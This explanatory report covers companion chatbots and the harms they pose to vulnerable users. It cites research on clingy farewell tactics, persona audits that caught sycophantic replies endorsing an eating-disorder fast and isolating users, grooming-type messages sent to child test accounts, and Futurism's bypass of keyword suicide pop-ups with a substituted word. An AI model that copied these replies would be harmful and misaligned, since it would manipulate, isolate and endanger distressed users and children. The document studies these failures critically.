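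Participants rated their feelings just after Jessie's reply. Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of the "one more thing" line, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. With the other tactics, anger led people to write more but not to stay longer, which suggests they sent short retorts. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they did so politely or otherwise softened their reply. One reassured a pleading Jessie that it had been "more than enough". After Jessie grabbed another by the arm, that participant offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

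Guilt had no measurable effect, as the researchers had expected after 15 minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot. We can infer little from this about someone as attached as Setzer was. In a follow-up with 1,160 adults, the "one more thing" line worked as well after 5 minutes as after 15, but neither is long enough for an attachment to form.

The participants also differed from real users. They were all adults, the researchers paid them, and they said goodbye because a pop-up told them to. De Freitas and colleagues suggest studying adolescents and long-term use in later research.

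People who read the needy and controlling replies were much more inclined to quit the app. They were also more inclined to think that someone should sue its maker, although few favoured a lawsuit. After the first experiment, participants discussed the chatbot on Reddit, where one called it "suddenly possessive and clingy" and another was reminded of a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide. However, they were reacting to an unfamiliar chatbot, and someone who loves a character may take the same words as devotion.

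The most effective line did the company no measurable harm. In an interview for Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas argued that people are bad at noticing this kind of manipulation, and that this makes it especially harmful. His own data support this less clearly, since participants rated all five tactics, including this one, as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. They seem to have noticed some manipulation but not minded it much. Whether users miss the manipulation or tolerate it, a company that watched only its complaints and cancellations would have no reason to remove the line.

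### Harm from warm replies

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) found most of the harm in replies that sounded kind. Such replies are harder to recognise as a problem than a message in which the chatbot describes grabbing someone's arm.

The researchers used nine simulated users. Eight were a man and a woman with each of four conditions: depression, an anxiety disorder, post-traumatic stress and an eating disorder. The ninth was an "incel", a member of an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of a partner. Language models drafted the descriptions, and a clinical psychologist chose the most suitable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then played all nine users on Replika, in boyfriend or girlfriend mode. Each user spent 40 exchanges getting acquainted with the chatbot, then went through nine risky scenarios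 from a pool of 25, with up to 15 turns in each. A second program checked whether the simulated users' messages stayed in character and on topic, and sent about a quarter back for rewriting.

GPT-5 labelled every reply as harmful or harmless in light of the message it answered. It labelled 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies harmful, though the paper's breakdown by type of persona adds up to slightly less, about 14%. When the researchers repeated the procedure on Character.AI, GPT-5 labelled 35.7% of 1,586 replies harmful.

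Very little of this was hostile. On Replika, 91% of replies supported the persona or mirrored what it had said, while fewer than 5% changed the subject or set a limit. This supportive style was harmless when a persona described a daughter who loved building things, but harmful when a persona with an eating disorder felt guilty about a meal and planned to eat nothing the next day. Replika praised that persona's self-awareness and promised support "in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what". When another persona drank every night to cope with flashbacks, Replika offered to "help you keep this going".

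Supportive replies were most often harmful when a persona said it intended to do something risky or asked for help doing it. Of the supportive replies to these messages, 71.8% were harmful on Replika and 60.3% on Character.AI, even though Character.AI's overall rate was much higher. When personas expressed a harmful belief, such as that they were worthless, 34.6% of Character.AI's supportive replies were harmful, compared with 13.8% of Replika's.

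This is sycophancy in a setting where agreement can injure someone. Juneja and Lomidze argue that companions need a wider emotional range, including hesitation and disapproval, which were almost absent from the replies. A reply can be warm and still refuse to help with a dangerous plan. A test that checks only for insults or threats would pass a chatbot that never refuses.

Some of Replika's replies also came close to the isolation found in coercive control. When a depressed persona withdrew from other people, the chatbot wrote, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." Nearly half of the replies in that scenario were harmful. The chatbot also suggested to a persona torn between Replika and a human partner that "choosing me" might lead to something better. The published messages to Setzer contain nothing this direct about his family or friends.

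These percentages come from scenarios the researchers designed to bring out failures, not from ordinary conversations. They chose Gemini partly because it would keep playing a disturbed character. The second program kept pulling the personas back to the dangerous topic, which a real person might have dropped. On Character.AI, the researchers used only two fairly neutral characters, "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend", and avoided ones with names like "Toxic Girlfriend". The results could easily be different with other characters.

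GPT-5's labels are also questionable. They matched the researchers' labels on 86.8% of the 250 exchanges labelled by hand, but if about 15% of those replies were harmful, a program that called every reply harmless would have matched on 85%. The finding that harm follows risky statements and warm answers is more convincing than the exact rates.

### Adults posing as children

Campaign groups had adults pose as children to test what the apps would write to them. For *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), a report by ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, testers registered on Character.AI as five invented children aged 12 to 15. The app did not accept 12-year-olds, so the 12-year-old's account gave her age as 13, but the tester told each character that she was 12.

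The testers chose ten popular characters to suit each child's interests and talked to each character for 15 minutes. They dropped those that gave only routine answers and talked to the other 26 again for 30 to 60 minutes at a time. In about 50 hours they logged 669 harmful replies, counting each reply once, however long it was. They classified 296 as grooming and sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation and addiction, 98 as violence and harm to self or others, 58 as mental health risks, and 44 as racism and hate speech.

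ParentsTogether Action summarises this as one harmful reply every five minutes. That rate cannot be compared with the percentages from the other studies because the report does not give the total number of replies. The testers raised sensitive topics in some conversations, and dropping the dull characters probably pushed the rate up. The broad definition of emotional manipulation covered encouraging a child to lie to parents and claiming to be human, but also "mimicking human connection", which nearly every companion does by design. The report does not mention any check on whether two people would label the same reply the same way. The full transcripts are public, so anyone who doubts the count can redo it.

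In one conversation, a character based on Gwen Stacy, from the Spider-Man stories, told a tester posing as a lonely 14-year-old that he did not need validation from anyone else. It also gave him tips for sneaking his phone into school so they could talk, though it had earlier suggested negotiating with his parents. The tester had proposed sneaking in the phone, and the character developed the idea, as the chatbot did with ideas Setzer raised in his conversations.

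Many characters also messaged testers first. When testers took a break, they received notifications and emails urging them to return, including one in which a romantic character "was growing impatient" with a 14-year-old. Such complaints about a child's absence resemble the pursuit described by victims of coercive control much more closely than anything in Setzer's published conversations does, even if software sends them on a schedule.

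Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion about Character.AI that April. Its testers used accounts modelled on teenagers and adults, with advice from Stanford's Brainstorm Lab, which studies technology and mental health. They worked through a published list of harms in relationships between people and chatbots, including domination, manipulation and verbal abuse. One character questioned whether a 17-year-old girl really cared about it. On every test account, some characters claimed to be real or to have feelings, although characters also repeatedly said that they were not human. In voice mode, some testers found that the restrictions on teenagers' accounts seemed to disappear.

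Robbie Torney told a Senate committee that Common Sense Media's programme was among the most comprehensive independent tests of chatbots (*Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025). However, its Character.AI assessment doesn't report how many hours or conversations the testing involved, or how many failures it found. The assessment shows that a teenager could receive such messages, but not how likely that was. Some prompts also invited them. For example, almost every character became abusive when a tester asked for brutal honesty "with cussing", which Common Sense Media itself treats as sycophancy.

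Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded*, which also gave results for Nomi and Replika, reported that testers easily got around age limits. Darja Djordjevic, a Stanford doctor who advised on the tests, was surprised by how quickly conversations became sexually explicit, according to The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots under force of law, assessment says* (2025).

### How the companies responded

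In their published replies, the companies did not dispute that the testers had received these messages. Alex Cardinell, who runs the company behind Nomi, told reporters that he supported stronger age checks as long as they protected users' privacy. He added that adults had found meaningful support in the app, including help with mental health problems, Egypt Independent reported.

Character.AI told the Washington Post that users had created two of the characters in the ParentsTogether Action tests, imitations of the actor Timothée Chalamet and the singer Chappell Roan, and that it had removed them. The removal addressed the use of celebrities' names, but the same model generated the lines of the characters that remained. The company gave a more general answer to the television programme 60 Minutes, which *AI chatbot platform raises alarm over child safety* quotes: "We have always prioritized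 safety for all users."

Character.AI later restricted chatting to adults, as ParentsTogether reported in *Character AI just became the first major AI chatbot platform to go 18+*. The tests with children's accounts were therefore run on an earlier version of the service. The farewell figures may also be out of date, since a company can replace its model overnight without users knowing.

### Longer chats and newer audits

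Most of these conversations lasted minutes, and some evidence suggests that short tests miss problems. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) tested therapy chatbots and found that their safeguards weakened as conversations went on. Two characters eventually supported a user in coming off antidepressants and provided a personal plan, and one encouraged the user to follow its advice over the doctor's. A tester who stopped after four exchanges would probably have recorded both as safe. Short conversations with invented users may therefore understate some risks, even while provocative prompts overstate others.

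*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined Replika, Nomi, Linky, Paradot and HiWaifu for "dark patterns", and not only in their conversations. Dark patterns are designs that steer users in ways that benefit the company at the users' expense, whether or not anyone intended it. A researcher followed a script through each app, before and after paying for a subscription, and came back after breaks of four and 25 hours to see what the app had sent. For the later stages, two colleagues independently annotated the recordings of each app and then compared their annotations.

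They found substantial dark patterns in all five apps. They counted 87 instances of misleading or hidden information alone, and disagreed about four. The count depends on how many screens an app has and how finely the annotators divide them, so it is better evidence of what kinds of pressure exist than of which app is worst. Replika's character keeps a diary, which adds to the impression that it has a life while the app is closed. Linky has slot-machine games and sends users unprompted messages from strangers who may be people or characters.

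Whenever the researcher closed a chat on HiWaifu, a pop-up suggested similar characters to talk to. The pop-up serves the same purpose as a clingy goodbye, but no language model has to write it, so retraining the model would not remove it.

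## What studies show about harm and benefit to vulnerable users

Tests like these measure only what the apps write. To learn how it affects the people who read it, researchers have to follow users over time and compare them with people who used a different chatbot or none.

### Why one death cannot settle the question

Besides the app, Setzer's anxiety and mood disorder, his trouble at school and the loss of his phone could all have contributed to his death. He also had access to a firearm. Andrew Anglemyer and colleagues reviewed studies of firearm access in 2014 and found that people with access had about three times the odds of dying by suicide.

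Some of these circumstances could be part of the same explanation as the app. Late nights on the app may have caused some of the school trouble, and anxiety may have first drawn him to the characters.

If the app caused Setzer's death, he would have lived without it. Whether that is true could depend on whether the alternative is no chatbot at all, the same app with a working age limit, or a Daenerys character that never wrote "come home". A jury can weigh the question using the evidence about one boy, but a scientist needs something to compare him with.

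Researchers cannot observe how one person would have fared without a chatbot, so they compare groups. The best method is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the chatbot, so that the groups start out alike on average. For suicide, such a trial is practically impossible. If 10 in 100,000 teenagers died by suicide each year and companion chatbots doubled the rate, researchers would need about 235,000 teenagers in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. No ethics board would allow this. Researchers could more realistically compare the chatbot use of teenagers who died by suicide with that of similar teenagers who did not. The main studies so far measure loneliness, wellbeing and dependence instead. These are related to suicide risk, but a small change in a loneliness score is very weak evidence of a change in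 anyone's risk of dying.

### Lonely people seek out companions

The most relevant survey, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), covered 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

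Users who mainly wanted companionship reported lower wellbeing, by 0.48 standard deviations, which is close to a medium difference by a common rule of thumb (0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium). The gap was wider among those who used the app intensively or told it a lot about themselves. Across all users, though, more intensive use went with higher wellbeing, so why people use a chatbot may matter more than how intensively they use it.

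The survey also found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use the app for companionship. Such people tend to have lower wellbeing anyway, and this kind of self-selection can make a harmless product look harmful. Take an invented town of 1,000 people, 200 of them lonely. The lonely ones rate their lives 4 out of 10 and everyone else says 7. A companion app arrives that has no effect on anyone, and 30% of the lonely people start using it, compared with 5% of the rest:

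- users: 60 lonely and 40 others, average rating 5.2
- non-users: 140 lonely and 760 others, average rating 6.5

The users are worse off by 1.3 points, although the app had no effect. If it had raised every user's rating by half a point, they would still be behind. Researchers can adjust for the loneliness they measure, but not for troubles they never asked about. A single survey therefore can't support the headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which announced the findings' publication in Nature Human Behaviour.

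*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. The researchers interpret this as displacement, meaning that the chatbot takes time from human company.

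The effect of intensive use on wellbeing through reduced company is tiny, roughly −0.02. This is the product of the link from intensive use to company (−0.17) and the link from company to wellbeing (about 0.14), both in standard deviations. How much people had used the app a year earlier did not directly predict their wellbeing. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use, so people may have turned to chatbots because they had already lost company. 63% of the original participants dropped out, and the most intensive users were among the likeliest to do so. If some of them left because they were doing badly, the study would understate the harm.

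Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed over 2,000 adults in four countries up to four times in a year, so they could better see whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. People who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased such use later felt more isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling more disconnected. The evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots is therefore better than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

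The limited research on teenagers has found similar results. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

### Trials with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal ones or anything they liked.

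The most widely noted result was that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much time to spend, so this result is as open to self-selection as a survey's would be. The links were also weak, with coefficients of 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4) and 0.10 for dependence (on a scale from 1 to 5). Loneliness fell slightly across the whole group over the month, but because everyone used a chatbot, no one can tell whether the chatbot or the season caused the drop.

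The randomized comparisons were less alarming. For the same amount of use, people who spoke to the expressive voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent. Neither finding fits the theory that a more human-like chatbot is always more harmful.

In a parallel study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. Most conversations were neutral or practical, and a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. Averages over all users are therefore weak evidence about the people most likely to become attached.

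In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people face to face. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to ChatGPT. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the trial ended, but the break did not improve mood or general wellbeing.

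This is better evidence of displacement than any of the surveys, because participants were randomly assigned to give up AI or keep it. It is weaker evidence about companions, because 84% of the participants used AI most often for work and other practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Someone who loses a tool may ask a colleague for help, but someone who loses a partner may grieve, as many Replika users did in 2023 and as Setzer's journal suggests he did in his last week.

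### A trial of warmer and colder chatbots

The closest thing to an experiment on companionship itself is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers found a pattern in a language model's internal numbers that corresponds to befriending the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings or showing interest in their life. They made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

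People who talked to the warm versions felt 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and became more interested in having an AI companion in future. They also enjoyed the chatbot less as time went on. In the first session they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. Psychologists associate wanting something more while liking it less with addiction.

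The researchers classified 23% of the participants as showing this pattern. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person developed it. Among people who also discussed emotional subjects, there was about one extra case for every 11 people. The pattern is an early sign of dependence, seen in a study of short daily chats, and is far from a clinical diagnosis.

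After a month, the warm versions had made ordinary adults more attached to the chatbot but had no measurable effect, on average, on their emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and wellbeing. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way, which rules out all but a very small average effect. Talking about emotional subjects left people slightly worse off than talking about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

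That average could hide serious harm to a few people, or harm to some and benefit to others. The trial compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so it measured the effect of warmth rather than of having a chatbot. It also didn't involve spending hours a night in a romantic story, and no participant was 14, as Setzer was.

### Relief from loneliness

Julian De Freitas led some of the best-known experiments on the benefits of companion chatbots and later studied how they respond to goodbyes. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 after talking to the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 after talking to a person. YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier.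 The groups were small, with 54 people in the chatbot group and 46 in the human one.

In a longer experiment, people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, and each session reduced their loneliness by about 6 points on average. Their scores before each session also gradually fell over the week, but so did those of a control group who only filled in a daily questionnaire. The experiment therefore did not show that the chatbot made people less lonely in any lasting way.

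In a third experiment, the researchers tested why it worked by instructing the same model to act as a caring companion, a businesslike assistant or a tool for sums and grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not fall with the tool. It seemed to fall mainly because people felt heard. The warmth that relieves loneliness also made Kirk's participants more attached, which makes the design problem harder.

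Talking to a chatbot may improve people's mood without making them less lonely over time. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-year students, who each day texted a fellow student they didn't know, talked to a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. After two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely. Sam improved students' mood more than the journal did, and the researchers stress that they found no sign of harm.

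Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that the students also needed a chance to care for someone, which a chatbot can't offer. Setzer seems to have believed that his chatbot did offer this, because he thought the character suffered when he was away. A chatbot that appears to need its user might relieve loneliness better than Sam, the study's chatbot, did, but it might also be much harder to stop using.

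### The Replika users who credited it with saving them

The strongest claim of benefit comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. Thirty (3%) volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One wrote that on at least one occasion it had been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life".

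These accounts deserve the same respect and caution as those of bereaved families, since each is one person's belief about what would otherwise have happened. The sample also favours positive accounts, because people the app had upset were less likely to still be using it a month later, and anyone who had died could not answer. A survey of current users would include some grateful people even if the app had harmed as many people as it helped.

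The researchers collected their data in late 2021, when Replika was a different product. It combined a language model with scripts, some of them written by clinical psychologists, and referred users who typed certain words about suicide or abuse to a crisis line. It was not programmed to start romantic relationships. The survey shows that some people in despair found a chatbot easier to talk to than a person, but not that a modern romantic character would help them. The scripts may have been part of what helped those thirty people.

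### Who seems most at risk

No study has produced a reliable profile of the user who comes to harm, but some traits recur. Fang and colleagues found that people who become attached to others more easily, and people who avoid their own emotions, were lonelier after four weeks. Those who trusted the chatbot more, had used companion apps before, or thought the chatbot shared their feelings were more dependent on it. The researchers treat these findings as ideas for further studies because they looked at many traits and did not randomly assign any of them.

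The evidence conflicts on whether loneliness makes users more vulnerable to harm from companion chatbots. Zhang's survey links using chatbots for companionship to lower wellbeing, especially for people who confide in them a lot. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports a survey in Guangzhou, China, in which companion users were less lonely than others, and the difference was greatest among people with few human connections. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between companion use and wellbeing was most positive for the loneliest adults.

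Separating use of a companion from dependence on it may reconcile these results. In Guangzhou, users who were more emotionally dependent were also lonelier. Support from other people may matter too. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness later, but it also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The benefit was stronger and the risk weaker for students with good support in real life, so companions may work best for people who need them least because they already have other support.

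Studies largely leave out the users researchers worry about most, because trials tend to exclude people in crisis, for good reasons. Elizabeth Dunn, who worked on both the student trial and the year-long survey, compares chatbots to potato chips, which are fine for a starving person but a poor diet. She says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

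### Why teenagers may be more vulnerable

All the trials described here enrolled adults, and participants in the ChatGPT trial were 40 years old on average. The case that teenagers face greater risks rests mostly on what psychologists know about adolescence in general.

The best-supported reason to think teenagers are more vulnerable is their weaker self-control. In a 2018 study of more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, Laurence Steinberg and colleagues found that self-regulation improved steadily until the mid-twenties, while the appetite for new and exciting experiences peaked at about 19. A 14-year-old is therefore likely to find it harder than an adult to close an absorbing chat late at night. In a crisis, he may also be more likely to act before the feeling passes. No study has directly tested either inference with companion chatbots.

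Attachment also changes during these years, as teenagers gradually turn to friends and romantic partners for the comfort they used to seek from their parents. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that companions can serve as a "safe haven" in distress, which is one of the roles of an attachment figure. An adult with a settled circle of friends would usually have other sources of comfort besides a chatbot, but a boy who has never had a girlfriend could experience romantic love for the first time with one and have nothing to compare it to. This is plausible, but no long-term study has shown how such a first relationship affects later ones.

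The claim that teenagers can't tell fiction from reality is the weakest of the three. Children can usually tell real people from invented ones well before they start school, and by 14 most know that a television queen is fictional. That knowledge may not protect them from the ELIZA effect, but adults are susceptible to it too. In Kirk's trial, four weeks with the warm versions raised people's belief that AI is conscious by about 5 points out of 100, while a single conversation had no measurable effect.

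## Safeguards for users in distress, from 2024 to 2026

In February 2024, Character Technologies had few safeguards on Character.AI for users in distress. The app filtered replies that broke its guidelines and reminded users that characters make everything up. It had no separate model for teenagers, reports for parents, reminders after long sessions or checks on the age a user entered. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that a pop-up with a suicide hotline number, which the company added later, was not active when Setzer died.

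Whether a suicidal user heard about a hotline therefore depended on what the model happened to write, and the replies Setzer got varied widely.

### Pop-ups and disclaimers, October 2024

Character.AI announced its first changes as news of Garcia's lawsuit broke. According to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*, keywords related to suicide or self-harm would bring up a message directing the user to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. The Decoder also reported that every chat would carry a warning that the AI is not real, and that users would get a notification after an hour.

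A keyword pop-up works separately from the language model. The software compares each message with a list of phrases and shows a panel if it finds a match. Unless the company also changes the prompt, the character then replies as it would have without the pop-up.

About a week later, Harrison Dupré tested the pop-up for an article on the news site Futurism, *After Teen’s Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots*. In 16 conversations with characters whose profiles offered support to people in distress, the pop-up appeared three times, in response to only two phrases. Statements as plain as "I want to end my life" did not trigger it, and when it did appear, she could ignore it and keep chatting. After she sent the company questions, more phrases triggered the pop-up, but adding a single word to one of them stopped it from appearing. The software was probably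 matching exact phrases rather than meaning.

Some characters made matters worse. One placed the user in a suicide scene before she had typed anything. Another, which claimed to specialise in crisis intervention, objected when she asked for a hotline, saying "You have me, why do you need other humans". Harrison Dupré picked these characters for their theme, so her results do not show how often ordinary chats went like this. But a phrase list that misses direct statements will miss them whichever character the user is talking to. In another Futurism test, a reporter told a character "I can't stop cutting myself" and saw no pop-up either.

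The new disclaimer resembled the line that every chat already carried, which had apparently not stopped Setzer from believing in Dany.

### A separate model for teenagers, December 2024

In December 2024 Character.AI introduced a second model for users under 18. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reports that the company had developed it in the previous month to steer conversations away from "sensitive or suggestive content". Filters also checked teenagers' messages and the characters' replies. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reports that minors could also no longer edit a character's replies. The company said the most explicit messages in Setzer's chats came from such edits.

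Dominic Perella, then the interim chief executive, told Axios that a company in AI entertainment wants people to enjoy talking to its models. A model that refuses every dark or romantic turn would be safer but a poor storyteller, so the company had a commercial reason to set loose limits.

ParentsTogether Action ran its 2025 tests after this change, on accounts registered to children, and the testers still recorded many replies that they classified as grooming or sexual exploitation. The teen model clearly did not prevent romantic exchanges. It may have made such replies rarer, but nobody ran the same test before it existed, so there is no baseline for comparison.

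The company also hid some characters from younger users. Futurism found that accounts with listed ages of 14, 16 and 17 could no longer open characters from *The Hunger Games* or *Twilight*, while an adult account could. All the protections for minors relied on an unverified date of birth, so a teenager could regain access to the characters by claiming to be 18.

### Weekly reports to parents, March 2025

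In December 2024 parents had no reliable way to find out that a child used the app. The parents in the first two lawsuits all told Axios that they hadn't known. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) describes the company's response, a weekly email that listed the teenager's average daily time on the platform, the characters they talked to most and the time spent with each, but not the messages themselves.

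Setzer's parents would have learned from such an email that their son was spending hours with a character on an app they had never heard of. But the teenager had to switch the reports on and enter a parent's email address. Setzer, who had secretly opened a second account on his mother's computer, would have been unlikely to do that.

Julia Freeland Fisher, an education researcher at the Clayton Christensen Institute, told Axios that figures on heavy use could still help parents. She worried more that coverage of extreme cases lets parents conclude "that's not my kid". Leaving out the transcripts protects teenagers' privacy, but parents can't tell from the report whether a teenager spent ten hours on a space adventure or ten hours talking about wanting to die.

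### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chat by 25 November. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company would first limit them to two hours of chat a day, then lower the limit over the following weeks. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with characters.

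Enforcing the ban required age assurance, which means estimating or verifying users' ages. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* describes a combination of Character.AI's own model and outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), the system first guessed a user's age from signals such as login information and activity on the platform, so many adults had to do nothing. Internet Matters, a British online safety charity, describes the next step, in which a user who wants to chat takes a selfie and may have to supply more evidence.

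PiunikaWeb reported that the age checks ran only in the United States when the ban took effect. Elsewhere, a 14-year-old who had claimed to be an adult could presumably keep chatting. The company extended the checks to Australia in early 2026, after the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, demanded information from it and three other companion services. eSafety found that none of the four had robust age verification. Chub AI, another of the four, withdrew from Australia instead of adding checks.

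### The steps of a crisis protocol

These changes were meant to limit who could use the app and what users would read. A crisis protocol covers what a service does when a user seems to be in danger, and new laws have begun to require companion services to have one. A full protocol has six steps: detect the risk, judge its severity, stop playing the character, respond, refer the person to help and, in the most serious cases, alert someone else.

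A company can detect suicidal thoughts in a text with a list of phrases, as in the early pop-up, or with a classifier, a program trained to estimate how likely the text is to express such thoughts. The company decides how high the estimate must be before the system flags the text.

Severity matters because suicidal ideation ranges from a passing wish to a plan. Clinicians often use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which Kelly Posner and colleagues at Columbia University developed. It has five levels of ideation:

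1. a wish to be dead or not to wake up
2. thoughts of killing oneself, without a method in mind
3. thoughts that include a method, but no intention of acting
4. some intention of acting, without a worked-out plan
5. a specific plan and the intention to carry it out

The scale has separate questions about behaviour, such as preparations or a past attempt. In common use, the fourth and fifth levels require immediate action, as does recent suicidal behaviour. When Setzer told the Daenerys character that he was considering something but didn't know if it would work, he was probably at the third level or above. A clinician would have asked next whether he intended to act.

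The third step, breaking character, applies mainly to companion apps, because an assistant isn't playing a character. If a chatbot playing a queen tells a user playing a young lord to call a hotline, he may take it as part of the story. The service can replace the character's reply with a plain message in its own name, or change the prompt so that the model stops writing as the character. Breaking character also carries a risk, because a user who trusts only the character may feel that it has abandoned him when he most needs help.

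A good response takes the person seriously and asks direct questions, without agreeing that things are hopeless or giving information about suicide methods. A referral should name a service that is open now and encourage the user to contact someone they trust. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that the company built referrals into ChatGPT's own replies, directing Americans to 988 and people in Britain to the Samaritans. A separate classifier blocks replies that break the rules.

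### Role-play, metaphor and long conversations

On a storytelling app, a user may write "I want to die" as a line for a wounded soldier. A detector that flags every such line will interrupt many harmless stories. But some people talk about themselves through a character, as Setzer did when he wrote to Dany as a member of her family, and the detector will miss them if it ignores anything that looks like fiction.

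Phrase lists don't catch metaphors. Harrison Dupré, posing as a 15-year-old, asked a character with a "suicidal tendency" to use a harmless word in place of "suicide". The character then described a romantic shared death without triggering the pop-up or the content warning. "Come home" had the same effect in Setzer's conversations, though he and the character had never agreed on it as a code. None of the published lines from his last exchange contains a word that a phrase list would likely catch.

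Safeguards can also weaken during long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have blocked. The Consumer Federation of America found the same problem in the therapy characters it tested.

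Warning signs may also be spread over several conversations. Setzer disclosed suicidal thoughts to one character in September 2023 and to another that winter, so a system that checked each chat separately would have treated these as isolated remarks. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger that can be used in later conversations if a serious concern arises. With such a note in its prompt, a model would have had context for interpreting "come home" as a possible reference to suicide.

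In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. Without the starting rates, a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The notes also record someone's worst moments, and keeping them only for a limited time, as OpenAI does, protects privacy. But a note that expired after a few weeks might have been gone by the end of February.

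### Why most flags would be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if few users are in danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Suppose the same share applied to a companion app with 20 million users, roughly the size of Character.AI in 2024, and that its detector flagged 95% of users at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly left alone 99% of everyone else (its specificity). In that week the detector would flag about 28,500 users at risk and 199,700 who were not, so about 88% of its alarms would be false.

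- users at risk: 20,000,000 × 0.0015 = 30,000
- correct flags: 30,000 × 0.95 = 28,500
- false alarms: 19,970,000 × 0.01 = 199,700
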